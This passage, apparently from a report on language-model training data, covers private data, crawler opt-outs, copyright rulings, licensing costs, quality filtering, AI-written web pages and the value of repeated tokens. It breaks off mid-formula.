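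Trask and Strahm's broader argument still holds despite these objections, because useful private data could be a tiny share of the total and still matter. The whole indexed web, at 510 trillion tokens, takes up about 2 petabytes as plain text, or roughly one 90-millionth of 180 zettabytes. Hospital notes, engineering reports and records of how a company resolved customers' problems show work that people rarely describe in public. Organisations rely on many of these records, so they have a reason to correct mistakes in them. No one has published a good estimate of how many tokens of such material exist.

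### Ways to use private data without handing it over

Trask and Strahm think owners withhold data mainly because selling it means giving up control. A buyer receives a perfect copy, can use it for any purpose, and may compete with the seller. They propose attribution-based control, which would let owners decide which of a model's answers their data may support and users decide which sources their answers draw on. Owners could then charge each time their data contributes to an answer, as musicians earn royalties.

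An ordinary model can't do this, because training mixes what the model learns from every source into the same parameters. One alternative is to train a separate part of the model on each owner's data and switch that part off if the owner withdraws. Another is retrieval, in which documents stay in the owner's database and the model looks up relevant passages when it answers a question.

Several other techniques are meant to protect the data during training. In federated learning, each hospital would train a copy of the model on its own records and send only the parameter changes to a coordinator, which would combine them. Those changes can still reveal something about patients. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, lets the coordinator add the changes together without reading them. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a chip that processes data without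 letting the machine's operator see it. Differential privacy adds random noise during training, so that the finished model would be almost the same with or without any one person's record.

Each technique has a drawback. Retrieval lets a model consult a document, but doesn't give it the general skills that come from training on millions of them. Giving each data owner a separate part of the model makes it harder for the model to connect one hospital's data with another's. The noise in differential privacy tends to hide rare cases, which may be what a developer wants from hospital records. Trask and Strahm compare the overhead of these techniques to that of encrypted web browsing. That comparison may be reasonable for enclaves, but calculating on encrypted numbers is usually far slower than ordinary arithmetic.

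The individual techniques work, but Trask and Strahm give no example of a leading model that combines them. They want DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build and test a combined system, and the government to give grants to the first organisations that adopt it. Even if the system worked, thousands of hospitals and companies would have to agree to join, and each would need to put its records into a usable form.

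Governments could start with the data they own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Data Crunch* proposes a US Data Accelerator, in which federal agencies would work with private partners to open their data and prepare it for AI training. An agency wouldn't need to use encryption or pay royalties to share weather records or old engineering reports that contain no personal information. It would still have to find the files and, for much of the National Archives, scan them.

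## Text that can be found but not freely used

A developer that finds a good newspaper archive may still be unable to train on it. The owner can ask developers not to crawl the site, forbid AI training in its terms, put the articles behind a paywall, hire a network company to block crawlers, or demand payment. Many owners have done at least one of these since 2023, and courts in the United States and Europe are still deciding which of these measures developers must respect.

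### How owners keep crawlers out

Website owners most often restrict crawlers with robots.txt, a plain text file in which they list crawlers by name and state which pages each may fetch. The format dates from the 1990s and helped keep search engines from overloading servers or crawling endless calendar pages. The file cannot block a crawler, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it.

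OpenAI said in August 2023 that its crawler, GPTBot, would obey robots.txt files. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that in 2025 tests, the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed these files as written. However, *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites evidence that crawlers obey stricter rules less often. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the network company Cloudflare documented the AI search company Perplexity using undeclared crawlers on sites that had refused its declared one.

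Terms of service are more flexible. An owner can use them to allow search engines but forbid AI developers, and may be able to sue a developer that breaks them. However, most crawlers ignore the terms. A paywall is more effective because it withholds the text, but it also turns away readers.

Cloudflare, which carries roughly a fifth of internet traffic, can refuse a crawler's request before it reaches the website. But some crawlers collect pages for both search and training, so blocking them to prevent training also blocks them for search. Cloudflare says these crawlers make up 36.6% of its verified crawler traffic. Under 1% of website owners block search crawlers, while 17% restrict AI training. Cloudflare had planned to block dual-purpose crawlers on any site that blocked training, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*.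 The setting it introduced in September 2026 instead lets Google, Apple and Microsoft keep fetching pages for search, so these companies still receive the text and the owner relies on their word that they won't train on it.

In July 2025 Cloudflare also began a private test of charging crawlers, in which a site could send a crawler the message "402 Payment Required" instead of the page. By the autumn of 2026 it had replaced this with "pay per use", according to AdExchanger's *Making AI Pay Its Way, With Cloudflare*. An AI company now offers to pay for the value it gets from a publisher's text, for example when a chatbot uses an article to answer a question. This works better for chatbots that look pages up than for pretraining, because it is hard to tell which answers a page in the pretraining data contributed to.

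### The first year of restrictions

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative measured how fast these refusals spread. They studied websites in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open corpora built from Common Crawl. Their sample combined the 2,000 sites that supplied the most tokens to each corpus (3,950 sites after removing duplicates) with 10,000 sites chosen at random from the 10 million that appear in all three. For each site, they checked monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a token as restricted if its site completely barred at least one crawler belonging to a major AI developer or a web archive.

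The share of restricted tokens rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Terms of service placed some restriction on a much larger share, 45–55% of all tokens.

This definition overstates how much text any one developer lost. Owners of the largest sites in C4 had barred OpenAI from 25.9% of those sites' tokens, Anthropic and Common Crawl from 13.3% each, and Meta from only 4.1%. Owners have to name each crawler they want to block, and many had apparently never heard of the smaller ones.

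Restrictions affected the largest sites most because of the kinds of sites they are. Half of the top 2,000 were news sites, compared with 5% of the random sample. About 53% carried advertising, compared with 5% of the random sample, and 25% had a paywall, compared with 2%. A newspaper loses money if a chatbot answers its readers' questions, and it probably has staff who can edit robots.txt. Most sites in the random sample belonged to organisations or individuals, who usually want people to find them.

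### Measurements since 2024

Longpre and colleagues predicted that the restricted share of the full corpora would rise by another 2–4 percentage points by April 2025. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) found a roughly consistent share in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. They applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, which removed 8% of its tokens.

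Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites in September 2025. About 10.6% barred GPTBot and 9.5% barred Common Crawl, but among the top thousand, 25.2% barred GPTBot. Among news sites, 55.4% of those that a rating service judged highly factual barred GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those it judged least factual. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens they sampled from before 2024 came from pages where the site now bars Common Crawl. This is well above Fan and colleagues' 8%, partly because the sample included only the most visited sites.

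Opt-outs from AI training are much less common on ordinary websites. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found that between 0.70% (Germany) and 3.82% (the Czech Republic) carried an opt-out. Most of the Czech opt-outs come from Shoptet, a host of online shops that switched on an opt-out by default, apparently in a single update around the end of August 2026. Without Shoptet, the Czech rate would be 0.84%. A developer that respects these opt-outs gives up the product pages of thousands of small shops, which is probably a minor loss.

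Such surveys miss some refusals. Lawenda's lists came from Common Crawl, which rarely records a site that blocks its crawler. In a random sample of registered Slovak addresses, 4.30% of working sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Blocking by a network company doesn't appear in robots.txt. The recent surveys mostly count websites instead of tokens, so their results can't be compared directly with the 5–7% figure from 2024.

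### American copyright rulings

In the United States, developers rely on fair use, which allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Judges consider why the work was copied, what kind of work it is, how much was copied, and whether the copying makes it harder for the owner to sell the work. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) explains that no court has settled how fair use applies to training in general.

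The case that revealed Anthropic's book scanning was the most favourable to developers. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. He didn't excuse the copies it had downloaded from pirate websites. Under this ruling, a developer can add a book to its training data for roughly the cost of buying and scanning one copy, but risks liability if it downloads the book from a pirate library.

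Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers only what the company did up to 25 August 2025 and gives it no licence for future books.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the thirteen authors suing it had no meaningful evidence that AI-written books would flood their market. Chhabria added that copying protected works to train AI without permission will often be illegal, and that companies will generally have to pay copyright holders. The decision did not make any text unavailable for training, but authors who sue later now know what evidence to bring.

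The first appeals court to rule, however, rejected a fair use defence. The Third Circuit's decision, on 29 September 2026, concerned ROSS Intelligence, which wanted to build a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw. Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, refused ROSS a licence, and ROSS had a contractor write about 25,000 training memos based on Westlaw's summaries of points of law. The court found harm to both Westlaw's existing business and a developing market for licensing the summaries as training data, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*.

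The court said that ROSS's tool, which only returned existing passages, differed from AI that writes new text. But if other courts accept the point about licensing, developers will find it harder to use text without paying, unless nobody sells it as training data. An owner that refuses to sell, as Thomson Reuters did, could keep its text out of training datasets altogether. That would matter most for specialised collections with no substitute. ROSS had a substitute in the judicial opinions, which were public.

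In the biggest open case, OpenAI asked a federal court in New York on 4 September 2026 to rule that pretraining on news articles is fair use. The judge had not ruled by early November. The case hasn't removed news from any developer's training data, but developers that use news may have to pay for it later. They could wait a long time to find out, as the parties have in Thomson Reuters's suit against ROSS, which began in 2020.

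### European opt-outs

A 2019 EU directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has expressly reserved that use. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect these reservations. Owners who opt out can still sell licences to use their text.

Whether the permission covers training a language model was long disputed. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (3 November 2026), on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, Szpunar concluded that training involves copying but that the permission applies. The conditions include lawful access and no valid opt-out (Hannes Snellman, *AI And Copyright*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice isn't bound by the opinion, though it usually follows its advisers. There was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions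 about training, so even a ruling that follows the opinion may not settle the matter.

Courts also disagree about what counts as a valid opt-out. For online text, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as its example, and robots.txt is the usual choice. A Dutch court ruled that a robots.txt file naming only certain AI crawlers was insufficient. The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026) argues that Szpunar's reasoning supports opt-outs written in ordinary language in a site's terms, since modern AI can understand them.

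Accepting opt-outs written in ordinary language could reduce the supply of text a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which sites' terms count. Longpre and colleagues found that restrictive terms covered about half of all tokens, while Lawenda estimates that including opt-outs in terms pages would increase the number of German sites that opt out by only about 5%. Longpre and colleagues included general bans on crawling and gave large publishers more weight because they counted tokens. Lawenda looked for explicit refusals of text mining or AI training and counted every site equally. Accepting ordinary-language terms would probably remove little text from small websites and a lot from large publishers.

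### What licensed text costs

Some owners block crawlers to sell access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, the *Washington Post*, *Bild* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others, because of licensing agreements. Publishers and developers rarely disclose how much text such an agreement covers or how long they negotiated, so outsiders cannot reliably calculate a price per token.

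Anthropic's settlement gives a rough figure for books. At $3,000 each, $1.5 billion pays for about 500,000 works. If each had as many tokens as the average volume in Harvard's collection, about 230,000, the price was

$3,000 ÷ 0.23 million tokens ≈ $13,000 per million tokens

The settlement price per million tokens would be higher if the books were shorter. Buying and scanning books costs about $40 per million tokens, over 300 times less than the settlement price, and commissioning new writing from experts costs about $50,000 per million tokens. The settlement is a poor guide to what a willing seller would accept, because Anthropic was paying to avoid a trial over piracy.

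A corpus the size of DeepSeek's would cost more than $400 billion at $13,000 per million tokens, or $1.3 billion at $40 per million. Developers can therefore afford to license such a corpus only if most of it is far cheaper than the settlement price, and much of the web presumably would be.

The number of sellers is a bigger problem. C4 alone draws on nearly 16 million websites. A developer can negotiate with a few hundred large publishers, but negotiating with the rest one by one would cost more in legal fees than in payments for the text. Standard offers through a company such as Cloudflare could solve this if enough website owners accept them.

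### Models trained only on permitted text

Leaving out text that a developer lacks permission to use made little difference to a model's general knowledge and reasoning in an experiment by Fan and colleagues. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. A model trained on the whole of FineWeb-Edu averaged 42.5% on ten tests of these abilities, and one trained only on pages whose sites had not opted out by January 2025 averaged 42.8%. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%.

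These results are reassuring but weak evidence. The permitted-text model's small lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande, where it scored 57.5%, the other model scored 52.2%, and guessing would give 50%. Without that test it trails by 0.3 points. Both models scored 32.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, so models this small were unlikely to reveal a gap in advanced knowledge. Both were also trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment tests whether the permitted text is worse, but not what happens when a developer has less of it.

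Excluding opted-out text did lower scores in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with and without text from medical sites that had opted out. On PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical papers, the model scored 63.0% with that text and 61.4% without it. On a set of health and science claims, it scored 46.9% with the text and 44.5% without it. The same comparison had shown almost no difference after much shorter training.

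News mattered less, probably because other sites republish it, and a publisher's opt-out covers only its own pages. Removing sites that had opted out only reduced the share of documents containing a long passage that also appears on the *New York Times* website from 0.354% to 0.267%.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) applies a stricter standard, including only text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Its builders collected 8 terabytes from 30 sources and trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size and training budget. Those Llama models date from 2023 and were trained on at most 2 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, the collection holds about 2 trillion tokens, or a sixteenth of DeepSeek's corpus.

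Other languages have much less. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents the largest openly licensed German collection, with 155 billion tokens. A developer training at today's scale on only openly licensed text would run short almost immediately. Respecting opt-outs excludes far less text. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss model whose developers did so retroactively, removing a site's old pages from the training data if the site had since barred the main AI crawlers.

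### Who loses access

If a developer's corpus has to grow 2.24-fold a year, losing a share x of the available text makes it run out sooner by

ln(1 / (1 − x)) ÷ ln 2.24 years

An 8% loss, as in FineWeb-Edu, sets dataset growth back by about five weeks. Losing 55%, the top of the range for terms of service, would set it back by a year. Even a further loss of 4 percentage points each year would be small compared with the growth in demand for data, which more than doubles annually. However, restrictions remove some of the best-maintained sites, so the lost tokens are probably more valuable on average than those that remain.

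Most developers lose less than this, because they keep the text they already have. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it visits a site, but its earlier copies remain in the archive, as Fan and colleagues point out. Refusals therefore mainly affect text published since 2023. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's text from 2020 and 2025 and found that the share from highly factual news outlets had fallen from 0.46% to 0.26%, but overall educational quality had not declined.

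New developers can download the same old Common Crawl snapshots as established companies, but they can't get the private crawls those companies made before site owners began to object. They also have less money for licences. For a while, unknown companies' crawlers were blocked less often because few robots.txt files mentioned them, but Cloudflare's new setting removes that advantage by blocking training crawlers as a category. Google still receives the blocked pages for search and could train on them as soon as an owner agreed, while a newcomer would have to start collecting them.

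## How high-quality text is identified and how much there is

A developer with permission to use every page on the web would still discard most of them. How much is left depends on what counts as high-quality text. Between 2022 and 2024, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the stock of high-quality text about fivefold because its researchers began counting ordinary web pages that pass a careful filter.

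### Two definitions of quality

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues defined high-quality text as text that had passed a human check of its quality or usefulness, a trait shared by the sources developers already valued. For example, scientists review each other's papers before publication, and volunteers correct Wikipedia articles for years. Some web pages also qualify, for example because many Reddit users upvoted links to them. Because this definition depends on a text's history, researchers can estimate the stock of high-quality text by counting books and papers.

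The 2024 version of the paper defines quality by how well models trained on the text perform, and the two definitions often give different results. A clear forum answer about a programming error may improve a model a great deal even though no editor has reviewed it, while a peer-reviewed paper may not help at all if text extraction has garbled the formulas.

Developers care more about a model's performance, but a single page has no measurable effect on it. They therefore use a classifier to choose pages and test its choices on whole datasets.

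### How a classifier filter works

A developer starts with labelled examples. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a large Llama 3 model rate a sample of pages for educational value from 0 to 5. DataComp-LM (DCLM), another 2024 corpus, used good and bad examples instead of ratings. The good examples were answers to instructions, plus posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and the bad ones were ordinary web pages. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added chatbot conversations to the good examples.

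The classifier trained on these labels has to be small enough to run on billions of pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier has 110 million parameters and can read only 512 tokens at once, or about 400 words. DCLM used fastText, an even simpler program that judges a page mainly by its words and short phrases. An older method keeps pages that a small language model predicts well. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this favours text resembling the small model's training data.

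The developer then chooses a threshold. FineWeb-Edu kept pages that scored at least 3, and DCLM kept the top tenth. The best threshold depends on how much compute the developer has, since a larger training run needs more text.

Finally, an ablation run tests the choice. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), for instance, describes training a model with 1 billion parameters on 103 billion tokens chosen by each filter. Models this small often do no better than chance on multiple-choice exams, so a better filter may not raise their scores at all. Ettinger and colleagues therefore measured how probable a small model finds the correct answer:

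bits per byte = −log₂ P(answer) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

If the model gives a ten-byte answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, which equals 10 bits, the result is 10 bits ÷ 10 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. A lower number is better, and it can improve long before the model starts choosing the right option.

### What the filters gained

FineWeb-Edu kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. Penedo and colleagues found that this filtering raised a small model's score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM beat the best earlier model with open training data by 6.6 points on MMLU, using 40% less compute. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC combined several classifiers to catch good pages that a single classifier would miss. It has about four times as many unique tokens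 of original text as DCLM. An 8-billion-parameter model trained for 1 trillion tokens on its best portion scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison in *CuraWeb*, a paper from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens from each of five corpora, including their own and Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. They also rated a sample of each corpus with a model trained on GPT-4o's judgements. The last column below converts their measure of topic variety into the number of equally common topics, out of a possible 26, that would give the same variety.

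| Corpus | Average of ten tests | MMLU | Quality rating | Equivalent number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuraWeb | 48.1% | 47.2% | 0.52 | 19.6 |
| DCLM | 46.3% | 39.2% | 0.45 | 19.8 |
| Nemotron-CC | 45.7% | 36.3% | 0.39 | 20.8 |
| Dolma 3 | 45.3% | 40.6% | 0.46 | 17.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 44.3% | 28.0% | 0.61 | 13.3 |

FineWeb-Edu has the highest quality rating, but training on it gives the lowest average test score. It is also the least varied dataset, with nearly half of its documents in three topics. Unfiltered Common Crawl is as varied as a dataset split evenly among 21.7 topics. A filter that strongly favors one kind of page can therefore produce a dataset whose individual pages rate highly but which trains a worse model.

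The table isn't enough to tell which corpus is best. Li and colleagues were testing their own corpus, and about 90% of its lead over DCLM comes from three of the ten tests: MMLU, a harder version of MMLU, and school mathematics. FineWeb-Edu's score of 28% on MMLU is barely better than guessing, yet Penedo and colleagues had found it especially good on that test. The results may differ because the two teams used different models and asked the questions in different ways.

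Differences in labels also make filters harder to compare. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that a new filter beat both random selection and a FineWeb-Edu-style filter at choosing data to train Gemma 3 models on 172 billion tokens. But the two filters' labels came from different language models, so the paper calls the comparison between them inconclusive.

### From raw crawl to training mix

Olmo 3 shows how much text each step removes. Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, running to the end of 2024.

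| Step | Documents left (billions) | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pages | 252.6 | – |
| Rules for spam, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 | 85% |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 | 67% |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 | 23% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 | 14% of the text |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 | 67% |

Only 1.2% of the documents reached the final mix, but many were removed for reasons other than quality. The rules dropped every page that wasn't in English, and many of the duplicates came from repeat visits to the same page. Of the English documents left after deduplication, about a third were used.

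In the last step, the team divided the documents into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality bands. To decide how much of each topic to use, it trained many tiny models on different mixtures and predicted from their results which mixture would work best. Within a topic, it dropped the worst documents and repeated the best ones up to seven times. This gave 4.51 trillion tokens from a pool of 8.14 trillion.

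The early filtering rules can matter as much as the classifier. Li and colleagues found that a standard set of rules would have kept 12.7 billion of their 39.1 billion documents, while their looser set kept 34.2 billion. One standard rule rejects pages on which fewer than 80% of characters are letters, which removes a lot of mathematics. Li and colleagues lowered this minimum to 26% and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip these rules. Their classifier then removed about a third of what remained.

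### The 2022 forecast

Villalobos and colleagues based their 2022 estimate on three well-known training datasets. About half of each was text from the web, such as filtered pages and social media conversations. Books made up 15–20%, scientific papers 10–20%, and code and news less than 10% each.

They then counted the parts that were easiest to count. Between 10 and 30 million digitised books, at 100,000 words each, suggested up to about 3 trillion words, but a separate estimate from publishing rates was lower, and combining the two gave 0.6 to 1.8 trillion. Up to 170 million papers of about 6,000 words added 0.6 to 1 trillion. Public code on GitHub added the equivalent of 0.3 to 4.2 trillion. Because books, papers and code together made up 30–50% of a good dataset, the researchers divided their total by that share:

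(books + papers + code) ÷ (0.3 to 0.5) ≈ 9 trillion words

The central estimate for the stock of high-quality text was about 11 trillion tokens, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. The stock was expected to grow by 4–5% a year, in line with the world economy. The largest training dataset already had about 2 trillion words, and datasets were doubling in size every 16 months.

Based on the past growth trend, the median date for running out of high-quality text was mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. A second projection, based on compute, gave early 2024. The paper concluded that developers would almost surely use up high-quality text before 2027 if trends continued. The central figures alone suggest a slightly later date than either projection, about August 2025, because growing from 2 to 9 trillion words at the past rate takes nearly three years.

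The weakest step was the division, which relied on the assumption that a good corpus would always need roughly the same proportions of books, papers and code. The supply of books therefore limited how much web text could count, no matter how many good web pages existed.

### Why Epoch AI revised it

Later experiments undermined that assumption. Models trained on RefinedWeb, which consists only of filtered and deduplicated web pages, outperformed models trained on several curated corpora. Another experiment used The Pile, one of the three datasets behind the 2022 estimate, and got much better results by raising the share of web text to 40–70%. Villalobos and colleagues write that counting carefully filtered web pages increased their estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Allowing for repeated passes over the same text multiplied the effective stock by a further two to five. Together, these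 changes moved the median date at which the stock runs out to 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues decided how much web text to count by asking how much a developer could discard before results suffered. They estimated, with 95% confidence, that 10–40% of deduplicated web text is usable. That is 51 to 204 trillion of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens, before counting any repeated use in training. Even the lower figure is more than Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

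The range depends heavily on judgement. In one experiment the researchers cite, discarding half of a deduplicated corpus gave the best results. Earlier filtering had already cut the raw text to a fifth of its size, so the final corpus was 10% of the original. RefinedWeb's filtering removed about 30%. Measured against deduplicated text alone, these results would suggest a usable share of 50% or more. However, the 510 trillion tokens include duplicate pages, so applying the share to all of them overstates the stock. Olmo 3's final selection, about a third of the deduplicated documents, falls inside the range.

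Datasets reached the 2022 paper's estimate of the whole high-quality stock, 9 trillion words, at about the predicted time. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, in April 2024. A year later, Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 29 trillion words, far above the top of the paper's range. These counts may include repeats and synthetic text, but developers clearly didn't stop at 9 trillion words, so the paper was wrong about when training data would run short.

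The estimate may have been about right for the amount of text that people had edited or reviewed, and nobody discovered a large new supply of books. Developers learned that they could use filtered web pages instead, at least for general language and knowledge.

Some kinds of text are still scarce. The Olmo 3 mix used its mathematical web pages about 4.5 times, its code three times, and its papers from the arXiv repository 2.4 times, while leaving out two-thirds of the general web documents. It included only about two-thirds of its Wikipedia text, although few sources have passed more human checks, so text was repeated because of its subject rather than because an editor had approved it.

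### What filters favour

Classifiers score pages on style as well as content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Average scores rose on all three classifiers tested, and between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

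The labels cause part of the problem. When three people rated each of 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting. A clear encyclopaedic style may also make the same facts easier to learn, in which case the higher scores are partly justified.

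A filter that helps with one skill can hurt another. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, Nemotron-CC came first on everyday physical reasoning and last on school mathematics, while FineWeb-Edu did best on elementary science questions and worst on MMLU. When Ettinger and colleagues adjusted the topics in their web text, the average score improved, but scores fell slightly on 13 of 54 tests. Choosing the mixture of topics using tests of mathematics, coding or question answering gave a different result each time.

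Developers choose filters by test results, so they may collect text that improves test scores more than it helps users. Ettinger and colleagues set four tests aside during development to check for this. The larger Olmo 3 model trailed Alibaba's Qwen2.5 by 2.8 points on the mathematics tests used in development and by 11.1 points on the mathematics test set aside. The wider gap is only suggestive, because the tests differ in difficulty and the model's training data also included synthetic mathematics written to resemble some of the development tests.

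Strict filtering causes the most problems in languages with little text. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes FineWeb2-HQ, which has separate classifiers for 20 languages and improved multilingual models. But in the experiments with 103 billion training tokens, keeping the best 10% of the Arabic text left so little that the researchers had to repeat it ten times.

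### Machine-written pages

New crawls contain a growing amount of text written by AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) estimates that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of web pages by August 2026. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, excluding pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

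The increase in AI text is uneven. It appeared on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English. It was on 29.5% of .com pages and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Sites that few others link to, including those of small businesses and local groups, accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth. The best-connected sites had the least, at 11.6%.

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a much lower figure, although it uses one of the same detectors. It covers 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. About 10% of those from July 2026 showed signs of AI writing or editing, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. The share was 35% among pages published after ChatGPT's launch. Most of the web is older than chatbots, as The Next Web (2026) notes, so an average over all pages understates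 how much new writing comes from AI.

The two estimates for English differ about threefold. Pew Research Center counts pages with "significant signs" of AI and doesn't correct for the detector's mistakes, while Visokay and colleagues adjust for missed AI text and false alarms. Leaving out very short pages may also raise their figure. These differences may not explain the whole gap.

Detectors sometimes flag human writing as AI text and sometimes miss AI text. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in early 2021, when hardly any AI text existed. Even after correction, Visokay and colleagues' estimates of the AI share in 2019 ranged from 0.8% to 4.9% across groups of sites, so an error of a few percentage points probably remains. One of their detectors, which they used only for English, found only 15% of the AI text in a test with other languages. Detection will also get harder as models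 write more like people.

Quality filters may not remove machine-written pages, because many are fluent and tidy. A classifier like Olmo 3's, which was trained with chatbot conversations as good examples, might even score them higher than human-written pages. Some of these pages are useful, but a page that a model wrote from common knowledge adds tokens but little for the next model to learn.

The new addresses Common Crawl collects each year hold around 14 trillion tokens. If AI wrote 35% of that text and 10–40% of the rest were usable, a year of crawling would yield between 0.9 and 3.6 trillion tokens of good human writing. That is at most a tenth of what Qwen3 used, and removing duplicates would reduce it further. Developers can keep using snapshots from before late 2022, which contain almost no AI text but don't cover later events.

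### Skills that few people write down

A filter can only select from what people have written, and experts leave a lot out. Qin and colleagues note that technical papers compress their reasoning and assume background knowledge. A paper may state a result and the method in two sentences, without the failed attempts or intermediate steps that a student would need. Such a paper would pass a quality filter, but a model trained on thousands of them might not learn how researchers work out what to try next.

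Practical work such as tool use leaves even less text. According to *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, JD.com therefore created its own examples. It combined simple tasks into harder ones, had a model carry them out in simulated conversations with users, and had another model reject poor attempts. Synthetic data made up more than 60% of the tokens used in mid-training. A developer that needs such examples can't get them by crawling more pages or loosening a filter, even if trillions of tokens of good prose remain unused.

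## Repeating, relaxing the filter or rewriting when good text runs short

A developer with enough compute to train on 10 trillion tokens, but only 2 trillion tokens of good text, can make up the difference in three ways. It can train on the good text five times, loosen its filter to let in weaker pages, or have a model rewrite the good text in other forms. The choice depends mainly on how much the model learns from each extra token. A third pass over an excellent textbook may teach the model more per token than a first pass over mediocre pages, but a thirtieth pass almost certainly won't.

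### What a repeated token is worth

The standard estimate comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens, and compared repeated text with fresh text at equal compute. From the results they fitted a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would teach a model as much:

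effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. With four epochs, R is 3, so the text is worth about as much as one pass over 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 3.7 times as many unique tokens.

| Epochs | Worth in fresh passes | Value of the last pass (fresh = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
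| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.08 |

However many times a developer repeats a text, it can't be worth more than 16 times its size in fresh data (1 + R*). Compute keeps rising with each repeat, so training for 40 epochs takes 2.5 times as much compute as training for 16 but yields less than 50% more effective data.

The formula works well for a few epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss (its average prediction error on new text) only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. But when models went through their text 44 times, their loss started to rise partway through training. The formula can't represent this because it never gives a repeated token a negative value.

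### When another pass does harm

Loss rises because of overfitting. A model with enough parameters can memorise the exact wording of its training documents, which improves its predictions on those documents and worsens them on everything else. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens as fresh ones in the Chinchilla formula and then add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form,

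penalty = P × R × N/U

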